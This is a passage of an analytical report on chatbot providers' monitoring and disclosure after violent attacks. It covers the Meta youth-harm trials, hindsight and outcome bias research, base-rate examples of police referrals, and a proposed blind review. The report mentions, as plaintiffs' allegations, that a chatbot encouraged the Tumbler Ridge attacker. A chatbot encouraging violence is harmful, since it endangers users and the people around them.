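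Juries and judges have now considered what the companies knew in three American cases:

- **New Mexico.** On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. It ordered the company to pay $375 million (Newsday (2026)). The state's complaint had cited a 2021 internal estimate that about 100,000 children a day received sexual harassment on Facebook and Instagram. In August a judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).
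- **Los Angeles.** A day after the New Mexico verdict, a jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. The $6 million award consists of $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026)), and so apparently did YouTube.
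- **Oakland, California.** In August four states, representing a larger group, put Meta on trial in federal court for allegedly hiding the risks to children. Meta settled within ten days for about $17 billion, payable over ten years, and agreed to limits on teenagers' use. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

The two New Mexico awards total $942 million, which is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts that profit at roughly $60 billion. In October, New Mexico won a separate $25 billion order over Meta's statements about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

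In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyers showed jurors documents in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and other executives discussed attracting children and teenagers and keeping them on the platform. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports the companies' response that nobody can blame their services for complex mental-health problems. Such documents are stronger evidence of what executives wanted than of what they knew about harm, since a company can pursue young customers without believing that it hurts them. The plaintiff also had to persuade the jury that the products had injured her in particular. The jury agreed and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube (Good Morning America (2026)), but its verdict about one woman doesn't establish how often these products harm other users.

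The Oakland settlement cost Meta far more money and revealed less than a full trial would have. Jurors had heard from Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, who testified that Meta put profit ahead of safety, and from the head of Instagram, who defended the company's record. They had not yet heard from Zuckerberg, whom lawyers expected to call. CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive* reports that in October Meta also settled with two plaintiffs whose case was due for trial in November. Both settlements benefited the plaintiffs, but each removed a chance for the public to see witnesses questioned about the documents.

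Lawyers may also have affected what the documents contain. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages, after finding evidence that its lawyers had advised researchers to block or alter findings about harm to teenagers. When she approved the settlement, the Oakland judge also raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

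### Which routes were fast, and which were thorough

| Case | Route | Delay | What remained hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigby | A third party told GCHQ; a parliamentary committee told the public | 15 days to GCHQ, 18 months to the public | The text of the exchange, the full contents of five accounts and how the software worked |
| Buffalo | Subpoenas from the state attorney general | 5 months | Probably much of the companies' internal discussion |
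| Facebook research | A leak by an employee | About 2 years after the best-known slide | Research the employee did not copy |
| Youth-harm lawsuits | Discovery and trial | Nearly 3 years from the states' lawsuit to their trial | Privileged documents, and testimony that settlements prevented |

The authorities learned about Adebowale's messages quickly, but they received only one exchange and a list of accounts. Legal discovery exposed a wider range of internal research but took years. An investigation like the one in Buffalo would best serve families who want to know within months what a company knew, provided the investigator also asks for staff messages.

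Leaks can be quick. The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's internal debate ten days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But leaks depend on an employee being willing to take the risk, and that employee chooses which documents to take. Facebook could call the coverage of Haugen's documents selective partly because no independent person had chosen them. A subpoena for every study on a subject is less open to that complaint.

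No company in these cases began by giving a full public account. Discord came closest by stating when the gunman first invited others to read the diary, though the diary was already in the news by then. Facebook published its annotated slides only after the leak.

### Where a chatbot provider differs

Other people can often see what someone does on social media, so a stranger can report a threatening post and researchers can collect public material without the company's help. In 2014 the British committee asked seven technology companies how they monitored their services, and found that most of them acted mainly when somebody complained. The committee pointed out that terrorists were unlikely to report each other. A chatbot user is even less likely to be reported, because there is no other person in the conversation. The nearest equivalent on a social platform is the Buffalo gunman's Discord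 diary, which held months of planning on the company's servers while nobody else was reading it. If a provider says nothing about such a conversation after an attack, outsiders may never learn that it existed.

That makes disclosure more valuable and also more intrusive. Many people who confide in a chatbot, unlike people who post on Instagram, don't expect anyone else to read what they write. If an attorney general published a flagged user's chats as readily as she published a killer's posts, she would do much more damage to privacy.

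A chatbot replies to its users, whereas Facebook's system only carried messages between Adebowale and Foxtrot, a human extremist who encouraged him and suggested a knife. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot itself encouraged the attacker. A chatbot transcript can therefore contain warning signs about both the user and the product, and a provider that gives it to the police to help them understand an attacker may also be giving them evidence against itself. Facebook had less to fear from disclosing Adebowale's messages because it had written none of them.

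Section 230, which ended the Buffalo families' claims, also protects AI companies less than social media companies, because it covers information that somebody else provides. An AI model composes each reply, so courts will probably treat replies as the company's own product, although the company could argue that its model only rearranges what users and websites have written. If courts do treat replies as the company's own product, more cases against AI companies will reach discovery.

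An AI model's replies are easier to test than Instagram's effects on its users. An investigator who has the original version of the model can enter the same messages a thousand times and count how often it encourages violence. Meta's researchers could not rerun a teenager's year on Instagram in this way. The test would show how the model tends to behave, but not that a reply caused a particular death. Providers can still argue that the causes were complex, as Meta and YouTube did in Los Angeles.

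Finally, a chatbot provider usually has both sides of a conversation in one place. New York's investigators had to piece together the Buffalo gunman's activity from several companies, and GCHQ was still missing the full contents of five of Adebowale's accounts a year later. Once a chatbot provider connects an account to a name, it can retrieve complete conversations with timestamps, so it has less excuse for a slow or partial answer. It may still miss a second account, as OpenAI did at first, and it can't see what the user told a competitor's chatbot.

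Encryption widens this difference. In December 2023 Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default for personal messages on Messenger, so it can no longer read most of them. If Adebowale and Foxtrot used Messenger today, Meta could truthfully say it had no way to see the threat. A chatbot provider can rarely say this, because its computers normally have to process the user's words in readable form to reply.

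## How does knowing the outcome distort judgments about missed warnings?

After an attack, a chatbot provider can usually retrieve the attacker's conversations in full, but everyone who reads them then knows that an attack followed, unlike the employee who read them beforehand. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment, and they distinguish two errors.

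Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, imagine a voter who gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency in August 2008 and decided after his victory that the chance had been at least 80%. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision worse because it turned out badly, and it can affect even people who estimate the odds correctly.

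Suppose a newspaper prints what the man in the warehouse case typed on 3 March. A reader who thinks anyone could have seen the stabbings coming may be showing hindsight bias. A reader who accepts that the chance of an attack looked like one in a thousand, but still thinks worse of the reviewer because two people were hurt, is showing outcome bias. Better statistics would not correct outcome bias here, because this reader already accepts the odds.

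### What the experiments found

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that started this research. Fischhoff gave students a short passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four endings had been. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a sentence that presented one of the endings as fact.

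Students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of beating the Gurkhas, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. False endings had the same effect. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38% chance, compared with 21% among students who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who read an ending rated it more likely than students who read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

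The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave the highest rating to the statement that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats. Those who believed in a Gurkha victory thought it much less important. Knowing the outcome probably affects how people read chat logs in a similar way. If they know that a teenager who wrote "They'll remember me" later shot people, they are likely to think she was describing a plan, but if they know she didn't, they are likely to see the message as ordinary teenage gloom.

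In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They overestimated what they would have known without being told. This can distort interviews with a provider's staff after an attack, because an employee may honestly remember being more worried than she was.

Fischhoff's later essay *Hindsight bias* credits Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor as a strong influence. After the Japanese attack, people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals that had been hard to pick out among many irrelevant ones. Wohlstetter wrote that after such an event "a signal is always crystal clear".

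Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an effect size (*d*) of 0.60, which means the gap between two groups' averages was 0.60 times the typical spread of answers within a group. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and their pooled estimate was only 0.12. Both this study and the other failed replication, from 2024, also looked for a link with depressive symptoms, so the two may not be fully independent.

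Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, find that knowing an outcome has a real but modest effect on how foreseeable it seems. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies and called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17, or a *d* of about 0.35. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more foreseeable than about 65% of people who don't know it would. The effect was larger for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, so 0.39 may be too high for someone reading a real user's file.

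Outcome bias looks stronger, at least in one well-known medical example. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. One was the decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision more highly when the operation succeeded.

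Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this experiment online with 692 people and found effects between 0.77 and 1.1. Participants had to confirm the 8% figure before they answered, so they did not have to guess the risk. Even those who said outcomes should not count showed the bias. In the original experiment, students saw both endings and could remember their earlier ratings, which probably reduced the effect. In the replication, each person saw only one ending, as the public does after an attack.

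### Judging a precaution, or a therapist

In a negligence case, a court must decide whether the defendant should have taken a precaution, given what it knew at the time. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested this question with 76 Stanford students, who listened to a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in the city of Duluth. The city could employ a winter operator for $100,000 a year to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million.

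The students had to apply a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. The formula requires any precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In Duluth, that meant hiring the operator if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

One group heard the evidence as a planning committee, before any flood, and 6 of its 25 members (24%) wanted to hire the operator. Another group heard the same testimony as a trial, after a flood, and 15 of its 26 members (58%) held the city liable for not hiring one. The testimony gives some support to the majority of the planning group, since the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, and never as high as the new bridge.

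Real juries might behave differently, because the participants were students who decided alone and got no instruction on the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. So a decision made beforehand isn't necessarily correct, and some of the gap between the groups could come from complacency among the planners.

The experiment closest to an AI company's decision about calling the police looked at how people judge therapists. Under *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling, a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect potential victims. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, Labine and Labine (1996) asked 297 local residents to read about the treatment of potentially dangerous patients. The patient became violent in one version and did not in another, while a third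 version gave no outcome. People who read that the patient became violent rated the violence as more foreseeable, thought the therapist had acted less reasonably, and were more likely to find the therapist negligent.

A modest bias can change many verdicts, because verdicts are yes-or-no and some people are always close to the threshold. In the Duluth study, a student whose estimate moved from 9% to 11% would have changed their verdict. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that up to 18–27% of observers might change their decision if they knew that an event had happened and the task was unfamiliar, according to a summary of Labine and Labine. Judging whether a chatbot user is dangerous will be unfamiliar to most jurors.

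Professional training gives uneven protection against hindsight bias. In one experiment with 235 psychiatrists, half learned that a patient had killed himself or someone else soon after release, and they rated the earlier risk higher than the others did. But they were not significantly more likely to call the care substandard. Members of a forensic psychiatry association showed little sign of bias. Judges seem less protected. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 article by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who found the bias in judges' assessments of negligence.

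*Psychiatric Malpractice Case Analysis* discusses an American case that shows how hard these judgments are. Wendell Williamson stopped taking his antipsychotic medication shortly after his last session with his psychiatrist, Myron Liptzin. Eight months later, his delusions fully returned. He shot and killed two people in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and later sued Liptzin. A jury awarded him $500,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict, finding that Liptzin could not have foreseen the shooting. The Tumbler Ridge attack also came almost eight months after the attacker was banned.

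### One correct referral in 250

A missed warning can also look clearer than it was because people forget the base rate, which is how common something is in a group before considering evidence about any one member. Violent talk is common and attacks are rare, so even a good rule for spotting attackers will mostly flag people who would never have attacked.

In a hypothetical example, a provider bans 50,000 accounts for violent content, and 5 of the account holders later attack somebody. The provider's rule for referring users to the police flags 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

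| | Later attacks someone | Never attacks anyone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to the police | 4 | 1,000 | 1,004 |
| Not referred | 1 | 48,995 | 48,996 |
| Total | 5 | 49,995 | 50,000 |

The referral rule is informative because it picks out 80% of attackers but only 2% of harmless users. Among banned users, 1 in 10,000 is an attacker, compared with about 1 in 250 of those referred. But the police would visit 1,000 harmless people to reach 4 of the 5 attackers.

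If the provider could cut its false alarms to 0.2% without missing any more attackers, it would refer about 100 harmless people, and 1 referral in 26 would be correct. In practice, a stricter rule usually misses more attackers. For example, a rule that requires people to name a target, a method and a time would exclude many who are only venting, but it would also miss any attacker who keeps the plan to himself.

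The signs in the rule were present in the files of 4 of the 5 attackers, but also in the files of 1,000 people who hurt nobody. After an attack, people tend to read the table starting from the attackers, so they correctly conclude that the signs were there but overlook the 1,000 others who showed them.

### What providers have published

Nobody outside the companies can fill in this table with real numbers. The best available figure is OpenAI's count of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo notes that the company did not break it down by country or type of threat, compare it with earlier quarters, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

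OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and cited two news reports. One was about the Brazilian farmer, who spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The other was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two examples out of more than 200 cannot show how often referrals are right. Even a full list of arrests would leave doubt, because a man the police stopped in time can look the same afterwards as a man who was never going to act.

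Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic gives no figure for violence or for referrals to the police. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, about 3.5%, and won 42,000 of those appeals, roughly one in nine. Because users appealed so few bans, we can't infer from this success rate how many of the other bans were mistakes.

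Brinsa (2026), a commentator, writes in the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks. One user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa adds that Anthropic has not published a threshold for either referral.

Both companies count their reports of child sexual exploitation much more precisely. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, for the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079 and breaks them down by how it found the material. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material but not threats of violence. The difference suggests providers could publish exact figures on violence if they had to.

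The number of files each reviewer has to read is also missing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. A lawyer preparing for trial may spend weeks on a conversation that a reviewer had minutes to judge.

### How a true disclosure can mislead

Retrospective disclosure usually follows an attack, so it covers the attacker's file and leaves out the thousands like it. In the invented example, the most likely lawsuit is over the one attacker the provider did not refer to the police. Nobody sues over the 48,995 harmless people it rightly did not refer, and few people will hear about the 1,000 it referred wrongly. A jury that sees only the attacker's file cannot tell whether it stood out from the others.

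The Tumbler Ridge conversations will have this problem once they are released. Readers will not see the messages of other users whom OpenAI's software flagged for the same reason as the attacker in June 2025. If the attacker's messages were far worse than the rest, the company's decision looks much harder to defend. If reviewers saw twenty similar accounts that week, the decision may have been typical, and the better question is whether the rule was too strict.

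OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing how many accounts received the same flag that month, how many of them a person read, how many staff considered referring and how many they referred. It would need to publish all of these totals, because a company can be as selective in its own defence as Facebook said journalists were in quoting its research. A provider that picked its own comparison cases, for example, could choose alarming ones and make any missed warning look ordinary.

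### When hindsight bias is no excuse

Lawyers defending a provider could cite this research. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested that defence lawyers might present their cases differently to counter the bias, and some legal scholars have gone further and proposed a higher burden of proof for plaintiffs. But while hindsight bias might lead people who know the outcome to overrate a warning, it can't explain why an employee wrote that warning down before the event.

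The alleged recommendation to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker matters because, if OpenAI's investigators made it in June 2025, the attack the following February cannot have influenced them. The company could still ask how often they made such recommendations. If they wanted to refer 300 users that year and managers refused 290 times, the recommendation would be weaker evidence about this particular user, but the refusals would raise serious questions about the managers.

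Low odds also don't settle whether a precaution was worth taking. Hand's formula can require a cheap precaution against a terrible harm even if the harm is very unlikely. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. Suppose a referral has a 1 in 250 chance of concerning a real attacker, the police would stop one attack in ten, and each attack would kill one person. The referral would then be worth making if its full cost were below about $5,200. That cost must include the harm to innocent people when officers arrive at their doors, which is hard to price and occasionally severe.

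Some precautions barely affect harmless users. The provider could have a second person read the file, or check a month later whether a banned user has opened another account. The provider has a strong reason not to call the police about everyone when only 1 in 250 would have attacked, but that ratio is a weak reason to skip these checks.

Outcomes can also be evidence of how good the earlier decision was. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for not systematically considering whether they are. Suppose half of a provider's reviewers read carefully and miss one future attacker in five, while the other half skim and miss four in five. If we know only that a reviewer missed an attacker, the chance that the reviewer was skimming rises from 50% to 80%. This inference is sound, but it becomes less useful once better evidence is available, such as an access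 log showing that the reviewer had the file open for eleven minutes.

The records that a provider keeps differ in how well they stand up to the charge of hindsight.

| Evidence | Could the outcome have shaped it? | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's dated note | No, if nobody has altered it | Someone may quote one worried note and omit nine calm ones |
| The referral threshold then in force | No | Staff may have followed a bad rule correctly |
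| Decisions on similar cases at the time | No | Someone has to decide which cases count as similar |
| Interviews with staff after the attack | Yes | Honest people may overstate what they foresaw |
| A statement that the company would refer the account today | Yes | It may reflect a new rule, the known outcome, or both |

Similar cases are probably the most neglected of these. If the provider in the warehouse case referred six users that spring whose messages were milder than the man's, the decision not to refer him was inconsistent with the company's own standard, and a reviewer could see that without knowing about the stabbings. If it referred only users who had named a date or a weapon, the head of investigations applied the usual rule, and criticism should be directed at whoever wrote that rule.

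### Which remedies work

Most of the obvious remedies for hindsight bias fail. In studies that Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed, researchers warned people about the bias, urged them to try harder and rewarded unbiased answers, but none of these worked. A coroner's reminder to a jury not to judge with hindsight will probably have little effect.

In some experiments, hindsight bias shrank when people had to give reasons why another outcome might have occurred, or list facts that supported it. In the Duluth experiment, the judge asked one group of students just to think about alternatives, and 56% of them held the city liable, compared with 58% of a group that got no such advice. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested a verdict form that makes jurors write the alternatives down, but they did not test it. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show a smaller bias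 overall, so any such form would need testing before a court relied on it.

Splitting a trial might do more to reduce this bias. In 1989 David Wexler and Robert Schopp proposed that jurors in psychiatric malpractice cases should decide whether the defendant was negligent before they learn what happened. Experiments suggest that splitting trials may lead juries to assign less liability, but Kamin and Rachlinski knew of no court that had split a trial to hide the outcome. Jurors would also guess that something had gone wrong, since otherwise nobody would be suing, and in a case like Tumbler Ridge they would already know what happened.

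Hiding the outcome from the people who judge the decision is the only method that could remove the bias completely. It is hard to arrange in a courtroom, but a regulator, an inquest or the provider itself could do it more easily, because none of them has to start with a jury that has heard the whole story.

### How a blind review could work

A blind review would mix the real file with similar ones and ask people who don't know the outcome to judge them all. In the warehouse case, it might run as follows:

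1. An organiser who will not judge the case copies the man's file as it stood on 5 March, then removes his name and everything the provider added later.
2. The organiser randomly draws 39 other files that the software flagged for the same reason in the same month, with similar scores. The provider's lawyers and the victims' lawyers may check the method but not pick the files.
3. Several trained reviewers who did not work on the case read all 40 files in random order, with about as much time for each as the original reviewer had.
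4. For each file, they estimate the chance of violence, write one reason to refer the user and one reason not to, and decide whether the threshold then in force called for a referral.
5. The organiser identifies the man's file and publishes how it ranked, together with the results for the other 39.

If almost every reviewer would have referred the man and hardly anyone else, hindsight bias doesn't account for the criticism. If they would have referred 25 of the 40 users, the provider's threshold or staffing was a much larger problem than one missed case. If his file ranked thirtieth, the original reviewer decided as most competent people would have.

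The organiser should not tell reviewers that one of the 40 users attacked somebody. That would suggest odds of 1 in 40, when the true rate might be closer to 1 in 10,000, and it would turn the review into a search for the attacker. Reviewers might still suspect an attack, because outside reviews usually follow one. A provider could avoid this by running blind reviews regularly, most of them on batches that contain no known attacker. Regular reviews would also show, before any incident, how often the provider's staff disagree about the same file.

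This method would let strangers read the private messages of 39 people who have probably done nothing wrong. Removing names and using reviewers who already have a duty of confidentiality would help, but the organiser should still publish only the results from the comparison files, not the conversations themselves.

A bigger obstacle is that reviewers may recognise a famous case. Journalists have already described many of the Tumbler Ridge conversations, and once the conversations are public it will be difficult to find a qualified reviewer who would not recognise them. An organiser could change incidental details or recruit reviewers abroad who have not followed the case, but neither would be reliable. For a famous attack, the blind review would have to happen in the first days, before the file leaks.

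A blind review also tests whether a decision was defensible, not why someone made it. If a panel agreed that the June 2025 account fell below OpenAI's threshold, that would support the company's claim that its reviewers applied the rule. But it would not resolve the plaintiffs' allegation that executives overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, because people can reach a defensible decision for a bad reason.

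## Would a duty to disclose make companies monitor less?

A company that expects strangers to read its files after an attack may decide to keep fewer files. The case against a duty of retrospective disclosure runs as follows:

1. Courts are more likely to hold a company liable for a danger it knew about.
2. Monitoring is how a provider learns about dangerous users and harmful replies.
3. A duty to disclose puts that knowledge in front of people who might sue.
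4. A provider can therefore reduce its liability by monitoring less, or by deleting what it finds sooner.

The first three steps are at least partly true. The fourth also depends on what else the company gains from monitoring.

### Is a company safer if it doesn't look?

A company's knowledge of a danger helps plaintiffs who sue it. According to Bond, the September lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge rely heavily on what OpenAI's investigators allegedly found and recommended, which the plaintiffs could not have alleged if OpenAI had never scanned conversations. They could still have sued over ChatGPT's replies, because a company can be liable for a badly designed product without knowing about the flaw. A company can also be negligent about a danger it didn't know of, if a reasonable company would have discovered it. Even in these cases, knowledge can increase the damages, because American juries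 can usually award punitive damages only if the company acted maliciously or consciously disregarded a danger.

Two American libel rulings in the 1990s gave online services a reason not to monitor what they carried. In 1991 a federal court in New York dismissed a claim against CompuServe, which had not reviewed the offending material. Four years later a New York state court held that a rival service, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly so that companies would not lose protection by moderating. It did so before anyone could measure how many companies had stopped monitoring.

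It is unclear whether Section 230 does the same for chatbots. In The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union expects more lawsuits to define when companies must report users to the police. Until courts decide, a provider can't know whether reading more conversations would increase or reduce its liability.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because people who sue can already get many of a company's records through discovery. A duty to disclose would matter most to families who would never have sued because they didn't know a flag existed.

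Some evidence supports the fourth step, but it concerns what employees write down rather than what software scans. For years Google set employees' chats to delete after 24 hours by default. In 2024 the judge in the federal antitrust case over Google's search engine criticised the lengths to which the company went to "avoid creating a paper trail". In 2025 current and former Meta employees told Congress that, about six weeks after Haugen's leak, the company had tightened its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022.

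OpenAI seems to have increased its monitoring of users after the Tumbler Ridge disclosures. It promised better detection of banned users who return, and in October it announced that ChatGPT would end some violent chats automatically. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no number of chats ended or accounts banned, so outsiders can't check how much monitoring has changed. OpenAI was also under pressure from ministers and courts. A provider that has escaped attention so far might decide to monitor less.

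Scanning also catches fraud, hacking and child abuse material, so a provider would lose a lot by switching it off. It would lose much less by telling reviewers to stop writing down their worries, or by cancelling a study of how its model responds to violent users. A duty to disclose would therefore probably discourage notes, research and written recommendations before it discouraged automatic flagging. Losing those records would still be serious, because they are the best evidence of what people at the company thought before an attack.

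### Would a duty to monitor close the gap?

A legislature could remove the incentive to stay ignorant by making providers liable for what they should have known. Providers might then all monitor less, making ignorance normal in the industry, but courts need not accept an industry's habits as reasonable. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried them at the time.

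An explicit duty to monitor would be clearer but would need inspectors. American banks are required to monitor for suspicious transactions. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering laws and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that it had left 92% of its transaction volume outside automatic monitoring for more than six years, largely to hold down costs.

The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) reports a proposal to apply the banking rules to chatbot companies. Marple, who runs Maiden Labs, a non-profit that studies AI risk, wants them to file suspicious-activity reports. Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, objects that companies forced to do police work might become government agents under American law. The Constitution's limits on police searches would then apply to them, and a court might exclude the evidence they found.

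American law on child sexual abuse material avoids that problem by requiring providers to report what they find without requiring them to search. As a result, some providers search far more than others. In 2023 Facebook sent nearly 18 million reports to the national clearing house and Apple sent 267. Much of that gap reflects the difference between a social network and a company that mainly sells devices, but Apple had also dropped a plan to scan users' photos after privacy groups objected. A law that made AI providers disclose only what they had noticed would similarly let them choose how much to monitor.

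Canada's Bill C-34 would limit a provider's choice to monitor less. Section 51 would require the provider to make its chatbot break off threatening conversations, and the provider can't do that without some way of detecting them. But it would not have to keep a record of what it detected.

### The fear of too many referrals

Civil-liberties groups mostly worry that companies will watch and report too much. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that proposals after Tumbler Ridge risk bringing private conversations with AI under state surveillance. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which the group republished, predicts that the bill's unclear duties and heavy fines would push companies to report more conversations to the police. In a March column, Geist (2026) warned that making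 companies liable for not reporting private chats would encourage corporate surveillance.

Some supporters of regulation share this concern. A policy brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, favours new rules for chatbots but argues against simply requiring companies to monitor and report private conversations. It recommends regulating how companies design their products instead.

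A duty to disclose after an attack could push providers to refer users beforehand, much as a duty to refer would. A provider that fails to refer a future attacker can expect the file to become public, but the public will probably never hear about the harmless people it refers. Suppose a provider expects each unreferred attacker to cost it $20 million, spends $200 on each referral, and believes that referring someone removes its liability. It would save money by referring anyone with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking. In the invented example of 50,000 banned accounts, where 1 in 10,000 users was an attacker, that would mean referring practically everyone.

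Banks face a similar imbalance. American regulators punish them for missing suspicious transactions but rarely for reporting too many. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled how high enough fines for missed reports lead banks to report so much that the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter.

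The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks about their work in 2017. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Banks want lighter duties, so the group had a reason to stress that figure. The figure also understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the government's database without contacting the bank. In a 2020 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, 72% of the federal investigators surveyed had used reports filed under the banking rules.

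The police could not handle chatbot referrals in quite the same way. A report about a bank transfer can stay in a database until another case makes it relevant, but the police must respond at once to a report that someone may soon kill people. Mike German, a former FBI agent quoted by The New York Times, warned that more reports might overwhelm the police, who can do little with reports that aren't timely, relevant and actionable. If officers respond to every report, they will often visit the homes of people who were only venting, some of whom will be in a mental-health crisis.

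OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, which doesn't seem like an overwhelming number yet. But without earlier figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the number has doubled or fallen since Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI also has options short of calling the police. Since July it has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. That can be much gentler than a police visit, though it could make things worse for a teenager whose violent thoughts are about an abusive parent.

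### What happened when therapists had to warn

The best-known evidence that a duty to report can backfire comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he wanted to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him, then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her. Her parents sued, and their case led to the 1976 *Tarasoff* ruling that therapists have a duty to protect potential victims. The duty applies even if the therapist failed to recognise a serious danger that professional standards should have revealed.

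Most states then adopted some version of this duty. Many require a therapist to act on a serious threat, usually against an identifiable person. Eleven others allow therapists to break confidentiality to give a warning but don't require it.

The economist Griffin Edwards used these differences to estimate the effect on homicides. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, compared each state's homicide rates before and after its law changed, using data from 1981 to 2003 and adjusting for national trends, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, policing and cocaine. Mandatory duties were associated with about 5% more homicides. The published version, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), put the increase at 0.4, which would be about four extra deaths a year per million people.

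He attributes this to patients hiding violent thoughts or avoiding treatment, and to therapists avoiding dangerous patients. In one survey he cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. But the rule exposed therapists to lawsuits, which gave them a reason to exaggerate its harm.

Several of his checks support the result. The estimated effect was larger for killings by people the victim knew, as one would expect from a duty that usually concerns identifiable victims. The laws also had no consistent link with car theft, larceny or robbery, so the result probably doesn't just reflect general crime trends.

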